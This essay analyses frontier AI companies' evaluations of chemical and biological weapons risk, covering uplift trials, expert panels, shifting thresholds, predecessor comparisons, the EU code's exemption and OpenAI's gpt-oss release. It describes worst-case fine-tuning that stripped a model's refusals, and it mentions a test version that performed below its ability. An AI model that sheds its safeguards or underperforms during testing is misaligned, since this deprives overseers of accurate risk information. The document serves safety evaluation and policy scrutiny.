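Anthropic's current findings about new weapons depend mostly on specialists, some of whom take part in trials while others act as judges. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the trial it had run for Opus 4.5, in which biologists write a laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. The grading rubric includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

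| Model | Average score with the model | Average score with internet only | Uplift ratio | Critical failures with the model | Result that Anthropic would have found notable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 0.668 | About 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 | Ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.64 | 0.37 | 1.73 | 4.3 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures |

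Both models gave specialists substantial help. Scores from the two trials aren't strictly comparable, because participants had four days in the first and three in the second. The second trial was small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. Even so, Anthropic found that the procedures written with the model were significantly better. No one in either group produced a complete procedure. All but two of those written with Mythos Preview had at least four critical failures, and the best had two.

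The last column is more troubling because Mythos Preview, with an average of 4.3 critical failures, would have met the standard that Anthropic had registered in advance for Opus 4.5. By then Anthropic had lowered the threshold from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 and no longer listed the ratio of 2 as a benchmark. It explained the new threshold by noting that the procedure is already known and published. It had also moved the trial from the evidence on new weapons to that on known ones. Anthropic already applied safeguards for known weapons, so the old standard would probably not have changed how it released the model.

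There is a case for the lower number. A single critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, so an average of 4.5 is far from success. To see how far, suppose the 18 failures are independent and equally likely. The chance that a procedure contains none of them is then

(1 − average failures ÷ 18)¹⁸.

At the old standard, an average of 4.5 fatal mistakes per procedure, about 0.6% of procedures, or one in 180, would have none. At Mythos Preview's average of 4.3, the share would be 0.7%. At the new standard of 1.8, it would be 15%, or about one in seven. The old standard was therefore an early warning, as Anthropic intended when it called it highly conservative, and the new one is much closer to the danger. By the time a model reaches the new standard, a fair number of the people using it might have a procedure with no fatal mistake on paper. Real failures tend to cluster in the weaker procedures,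 which would make flawless ones more common than these percentages at any given average.

In another exercise, Anthropic gave ten biologists with doctorates up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts judged that none of the plans both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. This is reassuring about the typical user, but ten participants are too few to rule out a success rate of around 25%. If a quarter of such users could produce a workable plan, all ten participants would still fail about 6% of the time. The exercise also had no control group, and the graders had to estimate how much of each plan came from the model.

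A panel of over a dozen experts probed the same model directly. They rated its uplift from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights only a world-leading expert could offer. Anthropic decided to treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of help with known weapons. It would take seriously the possibility of help with new weapons if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

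This rule lets readers see what would have changed the conclusion, which the 2025 reports did not. But it could easily miss a model that excels in only a few fields. Suppose 12 experts each test the model in their own specialty, and it deserves a 4 in one in five specialties. The chance that at least four experts give it a 4 is only about 21%. An attacker needs help only in the field where they lack expertise, so a single well-supported 4 should lead to more testing.

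These ratings can also overstate or understate how much a model helps. Several of the experts independently found that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this may partly be because people struggle to spot mistakes outside their own field, so they can rate a model as very helpful when it is misleading them. An expert can also underrate a model by dismissing it after a few bad answers or not knowing how to get good ones.

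### The decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic relied on the same kinds of evidence in September 2026 to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-2 threshold, meaning that it could replace leading specialists in developing new weapons. Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2 over the summer, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace these specialists.

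The biologists on Anthropic's panel gave the model a median uplift of 2, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 found the new model no better. Of the three chemistry experts, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. With so few people, one person's experience can decide the result, and the whole panel may have had fewer than ten members. If Anthropic had applied its April rule to chemistry alone, all three experts would have had to give the top score for the result to count as a warning.

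The experts' descriptions support the conclusion better than the numbers do. Both specialists and generalists found that the model kept returning to the same design and rarely produced a new idea. It gave optimistic plans and corrected them only when someone objected. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. A model with these faults is a poor replacement for a leading specialist, because a team would still need a specialist to check its work.

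One exercise produced contrary evidence. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise.

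This exercise comes close to testing for CB-2, since it measures whether a specialist still adds anything once everyone has the model. But with only five teams, no ranking could have shown a statistically significant advantage for the specialists. Even if expertise made no difference, the two specialist teams would come first and second one time in ten. The specialists also weren't world-leading, and world-leading ones might have kept a larger advantage. The exercise gives a reason to worry that CB-2 is near, and a larger exercise should follow.

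Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2 are no longer clearly reassuring either. In one of them, the model predicts how well short pieces of RNA will work and designs better ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same task to 57 skilled people since 2018. Anthropic set two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. On average, Mythos Preview passed the lower benchmark for both prediction and design, but not the upper one. The upper benchmark is very demanding because it compares the model's average over eight attempts with the best of 57 people.

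The model also had a limited budget. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task, and the model had two hours for running its tools and an allowance of a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic kept that allowance for Mythos 5.1. A million tokens of output from the newest model cost $40, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), while two to three hours of a specialist's time at $150 an hour would cost $300 to $450. A well-resourced team could afford to give the model many times more tokens, and models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget. Anthropic could check this and publish how the scores change as the allowance grows.

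The expert exercises may have underestimated the model for a different reason. Because they take a long time, Anthropic generally ran them on an earlier version, which had its safeguards removed. That version occasionally refused requests or performed below its ability, and Anthropic thinks some of the faults the experts found may be more pronounced in it than in the final model. Anthropic does not believe this affected the conclusion.

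Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but wanted more experts and an independent assessment. Both requests are reasonable because the conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of a few people chosen by the company. Anthropic could cite METR's separate testing of the model on automated AI research, but it described no comparable outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. An independent group with access to the unpublished ratings and transcripts could check whether the experts' reasons support the conclusion, without making sensitive material public. SecureBio, which has already reviewed one of Anthropic's broader risk reports, could do this before a release.

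## Declaring a new model no more dangerous than existing ones

Uplift trials and expert panels can take months, longer than the leading companies go between model releases. A company can skip much of the work by arguing that a new model differs too little from an existing one to change the risk. The company reasons that its earlier safety assessment still holds if the existing model is its own previous release, or that attackers would gain little by switching if the existing model came from another developer. In both cases the company has estimated only how much the risk changes, not how large it already was.

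### Comparing a model with its predecessor

In May 2025, for example, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08 on Anthropic's "creative biology" test, the set of unusual problems about engineering harmless organisms. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41 ± 0.1. Nobody knew what score would indicate danger, so Anthropic decided that a score similar to the older model's would be weak evidence that Opus 4 was below the higher of its two thresholds. It concluded that it had "weak evidence against a strong capability increase".

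That wording is about right. If the plus-or-minus figures are 95% margins of error, the margin on the difference is

√(0.08² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.13,

so the true difference could be anything from −0.09 to 0.17. The result is compatible with no improvement at all and with an improvement of about 40%, but not with a doubling. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably have given a narrower range.

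Matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet is reassuring only if other evidence had shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safe. The test gives little reason to think it was. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10%, though nobody had yet measured this. Both models scored more than four times as high.

The answer also depends on which tests a company compares. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, but it gave far more uplift in the planning trial, which measures a different ability. A company with only the two sets of questions could have reported that Opus 4 was no more capable than its predecessor and missed the strongest evidence that the model was more dangerous.

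Anthropic also pointed out the risk of "frog-boiling" in the creative biology test, where "gradual changes mask the crossing of important thresholds", so it declined to treat the test as strong evidence. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48, and Anthropic reported Opus 4's score as 0.47 instead of the earlier 0.45. Each model appears about level with the one before, but Opus 4.1 scored 17% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even that gap is within the margin of error, so it could be noise or the early stage of a real upward trend.

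### How small increases add up

Suppose a company fully tests a model and finds an uplift ratio of 1.2, well below its margin of 2.8. It then releases ten more models, each giving 10% more uplift than the last. The tenth gives about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as much uplift as the tested model.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original model | Uplift ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
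| Original | – | – | 1.20 |
| 1st | 10% | 10% | 1.32 |
| 3rd | 10% | 33% | 1.60 |
| 6th | 10% | 77% | 2.13 |
| 9th | 10% | 136% | 2.83 |
| 10th | 10% | 159% | 3.11 |

The ninth model exceeds the margin. A company that compares each model only with the one before would see the same 10% difference every time, so it would have no more reason to stop at the ninth release than at the first.

A comparison with the previous model might not even detect a 10% increase. Suppose the original model scores 0.30 on a test with a margin of error of 0.08, like Opus 4's on creative biology. A rise to 0.33 would be statistically significant only about 8% of the time. After five such increases, the score would be 0.48, and a comparison with the original model would find a significant difference almost 90% of the time.

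The company can fix this by comparing each release with the last model it tested in full, and running another full test when the increase passes a limit, say 25%. In the example, the third release is 33% above the original, so it gets a full test and becomes the new reference. The sixth and ninth releases get full tests for the same reason, and the company finds that the ninth has crossed the margin.

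The size of the permitted increase should depend on how much room is left. A company can safely skip a full test only if

uplift ratio of the reference model × (1 + permitted increase) < margin.

If the reference model's uplift ratio is 1.2 and the margin is 2.8, a new model's ratio could be more than double the reference model's before it reached the margin. If the reference model's ratio is 2.53, as Anthropic measured for Opus 4, an 11% increase would reach it. The measured ratio is also uncertain, so a careful company would use the upper end of its confidence interval, which for Opus 4 was already above 2.8.

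A company that skips the trial doesn't know the new model's uplift ratio. It has to infer the increase from automated tests, and no published formula converts a rise in test scores into a rise in uplift.

### Anthropic's triggers for full testing

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 sets out the company's rule at the time, which required comprehensive testing if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had it. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests in risky subjects corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure of training scale that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

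This rule compares each new model with the last fully tested one. If each model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no model would have four times as much as its predecessor. But the third release would have 3.4 times as much as the last fully tested model, and the fourth would have 5.1 times as much, which would trigger a full test. The time limit covers improvements that the tests miss, since a saturated test can't register a fourfold increase.

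The weakness is the choice of a fourfold increase as the trigger. Anthropic did not explain in the addendum how much additional uplift such an increase might bring, and the answer probably depends on how close the reference model is to a threshold. Yet the same trigger applied to a model far below the threshold and to Opus 4, which Anthropic could not place below its novice threshold.

Opus 4.1 came out less than three months after Opus 4 and met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated ones. It ran no uplift trials, had no experts probe the model, left out saturated tests and did not ask its government partners to examine the model. Opus 4.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on five of the seven biology scores published for both models and lower on two. The largest rise was 0.02 and the largest fall was 0.05.

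These results are good evidence that the tested abilities had changed little. Without human participants, the tests couldn't rule out an 11% rise in uplift, but the decision didn't depend on that, because Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 the same stronger safeguards as Opus 4. The comparison mattered more for the higher threshold, which then concerned help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic had cleared Opus 4 on that threshold partly because a specialist who probed it for two days found it about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been far from the threshold. So part of the case for Opus 4.1 relied on two successive comparisons, leading back to a model from early 2025.

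A comparison can also carry over mistakes in the earlier assessment. While preparing the addendum, Anthropic found that it had published incorrect scores for Opus 4 on two criteria of its DNA-screening test. The mistake was harmless, but Anthropic caught it only because it reran the test.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets rules for the scope, timing and outside review of risk reports. The company still compares new models with earlier ones, as its decision on Sonnet 5 shows.

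Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since this would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company has a similar but milder incentive not to declare a model "notably more capable", because doing so triggers more testing and delays release. A trigger that an outsider can check, such as a date, is harder to manipulate than one that depends on the company's reading of its own test scores.

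### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU code

The European Union's voluntary code has the most detailed published rules on this kind of argument. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it compares well with a "safe reference model". The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
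- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards or a new architecture, that could materially raise the risk.

The reference model must also qualify. Normally it must have gone through the code's full risk assessment, the company must have found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. The company must also know enough about how the model works, a condition that counts as met if the company built it. An exempted model has skipped parts of the full assessment, so on the natural reading it can't serve as the reference for the next one. This would prevent a company from using the exemption for a series of small steps by comparing each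 new model with the last.

This protection has a gap. A model already on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment, provided the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exemption was a sensible way to start, since no model could have completed a process that didn't yet exist, but it means some comparisons may rest on assessments much less thorough than the code now requires.

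A noisy test has a wide margin of error, so a company could argue that even a sizeable increase falls "within a negligible margin of error". The code guards against this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what the company knows about the reference model. On the creative biology test, a company that took this requirement seriously would have to allow for the possibility that Opus 4 was 0.17 better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the measured difference was 0.04.

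Companies that use the exemption don't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or publish a summary of the model's risk report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, shows that they can also skip the six-monthly updates the code otherwise requires for their most capable models, if the exemption covers every risk they have identified. They do have to explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped.

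The argument is most convincing when the reference model is the stronger one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. A smaller model could still be better at one dangerous task, so the code requires the comparison to hold on every relevant benchmark.

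### The gpt-oss release

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked beforehand whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the "High" level in the company's safety policy, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The second question is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists.

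To answer both, Wallace, Watkins and other OpenAI staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, then trained it to use a web browser and solve biology problems, including some that experts had written. Testing this version was much more informative than testing the one OpenAI planned to publish, which scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them.

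They compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below High, and with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which are open models from Chinese developers.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
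| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |
| Average of four SecureBio tests | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek, the only one tested |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. The retrained model also performed worse than o3 in computer security. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release.

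The comparison gave gpt-oss an advantage over other open models, which strengthens the case that it is no more dangerous than they are. OpenAI retrained only its own model, and in its own tests it gave the others no web browser. Most of gpt-oss's gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and an attacker could do both to the other models. With equal treatment, gpt-oss would probably have had a smaller lead, or none.

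The comparison could also have missed some added risk because Wallace and colleagues counted only test scores. They acknowledged that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain. Two models with equal scores add different amounts of risk if far more people can use one of them. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end chip and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, whereas Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs a rack of expensive hardware.

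METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method and together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. As a result, it added training data on debugging laboratory procedures and a new test whose answers were not online. This is more outside scrutiny than most comparative claims get, though the reviewers had only an early draft, some unpublished details and an hour to question the researchers.

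A claim that a new model adds little danger beyond existing ones can depend heavily on when other developers release theirs. When the work began, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI added them to the comparison and cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. If those two models had come out a few months later, OpenAI would have had a weaker case for the same model with the same scores.

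### Whether added risk is the right measure

The argument for measuring marginal risk is that an attacker will use the best tool available. In the invented world with 100 expected deaths a year without AI, suppose anyone can already download a model with an uplift ratio of 2.5, which raises the total to 250. A new open model with a ratio of 2.6 would raise it to 260. Withholding the new model would prevent ten expected deaths a year, but a developer that ignored what others had released would overestimate the number as 160. Society would also lose whatever good the new model might do.

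This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can allow an unacceptable total risk when every developer uses it. Suppose the public can tolerate 200 additional deaths a year, and each developer considers an increase of 50 too small to matter. Four such releases reach that limit. The fifth exceeds it, but its developer can truthfully report that its model added no more deaths than each of the others did. Each release also raises the baseline for the next, so developers can cite one another indefinitely without anyone showing that the total is acceptable.

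The EU code doesn't require a company to follow its security measures against theft for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, according to the Future of Life Institute's edition. Guarding such a model has little point, because a thief could download a more capable one for free. But each more capable open release also exempts every company with a weaker model from those measures, whether or not anyone has established that the open model is safe.

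A developer may answer that rivals will soon release an equally capable model anyway. A rival's release can reduce the harm added by the developer's own release, but doesn't remove it. If a release adds 50 expected deaths a year and a rival would have published an equivalent model six months later, the release is responsible for about 25 expected deaths. The developer also has to be right about what the rival will do, and the rival may be basing its decision on the same prediction about the developer.

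Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push capabilities to high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements", and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, first asking whether the model could reach High, regardless of what rivals had released. The answer mattered most to its case, and the model was closer to High than "below o3" suggests, because OpenAI already expected some of o3's successors to reach High.

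The requirement to consider both marginal and total risk is harder to apply once the total is already too high. One more open model might add almost no risk, in which case blocking it would achieve little. Regulators could reasonably allow the release for that reason, but they would have to reduce the total risk by other means, such as better screening of DNA orders. The small increase would not be evidence that open models are safe.

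The same ambiguity can affect rules for the whole industry. According to GovAI's account of Anthropic's current policy, the company recommends that developers whose models reach certain thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. A long series of developers could each make this argument successfully if the comparison is with the risk just before their own release, but the later ones would fail if it is with the risk in a fixed year.

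A company cannot undo an open-weight release if the comparison turns out to be wrong. When it finds a problem in a model on its own servers, it can add filters or withdraw the model. OpenAI acknowledged that after an open release it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. The EU code's six-month period for replacing a failed reference model is of little help with open weights, because people will keep the copies they have downloaded.

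Wallace and colleagues put more weight on marginal risk than OpenAI had for earlier models, partly because there is no remedy after release. The lack of a remedy is at least as good a reason to put more weight on absolute risk. People will keep finding better ways to retrain and use a published model, so its danger can grow for years while the comparison that justified its release stays fixed at the release date. A developer can reduce this problem by offering the model through its own servers first and publishing the weights later, which the EU code lists as an example of a safeguard. The delay gives outside researchers time to find abilities that the developer's tests missed, while the developer can still act on them.

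## How the choice of threshold changes release decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released two models whose uplift ratios in the planning trial were below 2.8, the highest it considered acceptable. It released Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 1.70, with its ordinary protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). It released Claude Opus 4, which scored 2.53, under the stricter ASL-3 because, it said, further testing might still show that the model had reached the threshold for helping novices.

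Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards that the stricter level added. Separate language models scan requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes the model harder to steal, and required two people to authorise some sensitive actions.

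### What "cannot rule out" means

A company that required proof of danger before adding safeguards would have released both models without them. If it instead required proof of safety before leaving safeguards out, the same trial and threshold would have led it to add them to Opus 4, whose confidence interval extends well past 2.8, and perhaps to Sonnet 4 too.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on a list of tests fixed in advance and began to require an "affirmative case" that a model is far enough from a threshold. Under such a rule, as in an equivalence test, a small trial no longer helps a company avoid safeguards.

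The trial probably mattered less to the Opus 4 decision than readers might infer from its numbers. Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were needed and to start improving them. Opus 4 would therefore probably have had the same safeguards if the trial's ratio had been 1.5. Anthropic also called the step provisional and said it might return to ASL-2 if more testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

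The 2.8 threshold mattered more for Sonnet 4, which had no such decision pending. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the level of concern. That claim was too strong, since the results of both long virology tasks were inconclusive.

### A rule for adding safeguards

A company can do better than asking whether a ratio is above or below a line. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, including engineering, computing time and the useful work they block. Let L be the loss they would prevent if the model's uplift is above the margin, and P the probability that it is. Leaving the safeguards out costs P × L on average, so they are worth adding when

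P > C ÷ L.

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if uplift exceeds the margin. The cost is 5% of the loss, so the company should add the safeguards if the chance that uplift exceeds the margin is greater than 5%.

The table applies this rule to the planning trial with a margin of 2.8. Anthropic did not define its plus-or-minus figures, so the table has a row for each possible meaning. The probabilities assume no prior view about the ratio.

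| Meaning of the plus-or-minus figure | Opus 4: chance of exceeding 2.8 | Opus 4: expected loss | Sonnet 4: chance of exceeding 2.8 | Sonnet 4: expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard deviation | 29% | $290 million | 0.5% | $5 million |
| 95% half-width | 36% | $360 million | 4.6% | $46 million |
| Standard error | 43% | $430 million | 20% | $200 million |

Opus 4 needs the safeguards under all three readings. Sonnet 4 needs them under only one, though it narrowly falls short of requiring them under another. The decision about Sonnet 4 can therefore depend on how one interprets the undefined error bar.

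The standard-error reading of "±" is very unlikely, but the other two readings can also lead to opposite decisions. On the half-width reading, safeguards for Sonnet 4 are worth adding if the loss is more than about 22 times their cost. On the standard-deviation reading, the loss must be more than about 200 times their cost. If the loss falls between those two thresholds, as it easily could for a risk of mass death, the decision depends on what Anthropic meant by "±".

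Deloitte's reassuring report on Sonnet 4 would lower all three of its probabilities, but Anthropic used an earlier, probably weaker version in the trial, which would raise them.

The rule also has a bias that statistics cannot remove, because the company pays most of C while the public would suffer most of L. A company that counts only its own costs and losses will therefore set the cutoff too high. Weak safeguards also raise the cutoff. If they would prevent only half of the $1 billion loss, the cutoff doubles to 10%, even though the model is just as dangerous. A company with weak safeguards should therefore also consider strengthening them or delaying release.

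### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* commits the company not to release a model that reaches its High level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help. Read literally, the commitment applies only to a model that has this ability, and it leaves open what happens when OpenAI is unsure whether a model has it.

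In practice OpenAI has acted much as Anthropic did, for example when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with the safeguards for High as a precaution. OpenAI has since announced that it "cannot rule out" that a newer model has reached Critical, the level above High, in computer security. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High. This matters because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

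Google DeepMind allows for uncertainty in its early-warning tests by setting an "alert threshold" below its critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra protections. The tests should therefore flag a model before it reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some protections before that point. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added lower "tracked" levels in some subjects.

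In August 2025, for example, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had reached the critical level. It released the model with additional protections but published very little about them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

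With a lower alert threshold, a company misses fewer dangerous models but adds unnecessary safeguards more often. Suppose the real danger begins at a ratio of 2.8 and a trial is about as imprecise as Anthropic's, with a standard error of 0.30 on the logarithmic scale. The table shows the outcomes at different thresholds if the company adds safeguards whenever the measured ratio is above the threshold.

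| Line for the measured ratio | Chance of clearing a model whose true ratio is 2.8 | Chance of adding safeguards to a model whose true ratio is 1.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.8 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2.0 | 13% | 4% |
| 1.7 | 5% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 23% |

If the company sets the threshold at the margin, it will miss half of the models whose true uplift is exactly at the margin. To miss only 5% of them, it would have to set the threshold at about 1.7, Sonnet 4's score. A larger trial would reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

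### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic rewrote its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, on 26 May 2026. It published the system card for Opus 4.8 two days later and released Mythos 5 about two weeks later.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached this threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, make and use exceptionally destructive weapons. Under version 3.3, a model reaches it only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. That means being able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

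| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Harder to reach |
| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to reach |
| Team using the model | Moderately resourced, with expert backing | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
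| Baseline | None given in the definition | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | More precise |

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It believed that its reasons for placing past models below the old threshold would also apply to the new one. But in its public log of policy updates, Anthropic wrote that it "revises" the threshold to track the threat better.

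In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Mowshowitz accepted "revision" as a description of the threshold change but called "clarification" a poor one, because the new threshold is "strictly harder" to pass. Mowshowitz also doubted that the lack of a leading specialist is the only barrier that matters. Several smaller barriers may together protect the public, and a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. A model that lowers those smaller barriers could be dangerous without replacing a leading specialist.

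*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that a model can be below the new threshold and still have reached the old one. Anthropic skipped some tests of Opus 4.8 because the model was generally weaker than Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological tests.

Anthropic's new threshold requires a model to be able to replace a specialist, but it also requires less potential damage than the old one, so a model could reach either threshold without reaching the other. A model that could replace a specialist in developing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would reach only the new threshold. One that made an expert team far more likely to build something much worse, but still left the team needing a specialist, would reach only the old one.

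The change in the kind of help probably matters more for current models, which help experts a great deal but still need them. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the old wording about help. The company could still have placed the model below the old threshold, but only by arguing that the damage would not go far beyond COVID-19. Under the new wording, it could instead argue that the model still needs specialists.

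To tell a clarification from a loosening, a company can apply the old and new wordings to the same models. If every past and realistic future model gets the same answer under both, the change is only a clarification. If a plausible model would have needed stronger safeguards under the old wording but not under the new one, the company has loosened the threshold in at least that case. By this test, Anthropic made a real change, stricter in one respect and looser in another. The new wording is more specific and easier to test, so the change isn't necessarily bad. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing its conclusion under both wordings for the next few models.

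The practical effect was limited because Anthropic kept the same safeguards for CB-2. Reaching CB-2 does not prevent a release, but it commits Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to harm, and advise policymakers on detecting them.

Changing a threshold when a model is close to it is another warning sign, because the company may already know which wording the model would pass. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it covered, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting round the filters. This argument is reasonable for novices,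 but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it months earlier.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* gives another example from the same release. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but according to the critique it had not done so when it released Opus 4. The criticism is fair, but the word "quietly" is less so, since Anthropic had recorded in its changelog on 31 March 2025 that it was dropping the promise because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

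Anthropic was more open when it changed its threshold for automated research in July 2026. One way to reach that threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI. Anthropic now also requires the new rate to be double the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. It explained that a model would therefore not count if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Readers can see which cases Anthropic has excluded and why, even if they disagree.

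### Trials take longer than releases

Companies rarely have time to run a good trial before a release. Righetti, who helped run the Active Site laboratory trial, wrote for METR that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Four new frontier models came out during that eight-week trial.

Righetti proposes that independent teams run in-depth trials of several models at once about twice a year, while companies keep running quick tests on every model. The trials would show how far to trust the quick tests in the months between.

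According to Righetti, the scarcest resource for running a trial is people who can organise it, rather than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti estimates that creating the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A company can reuse a set of questions for every new model, but models often saturate it within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing an extra model with participants who are already there is fairly easy, though each group still needs enough people to measure that model's effect. Several companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials.

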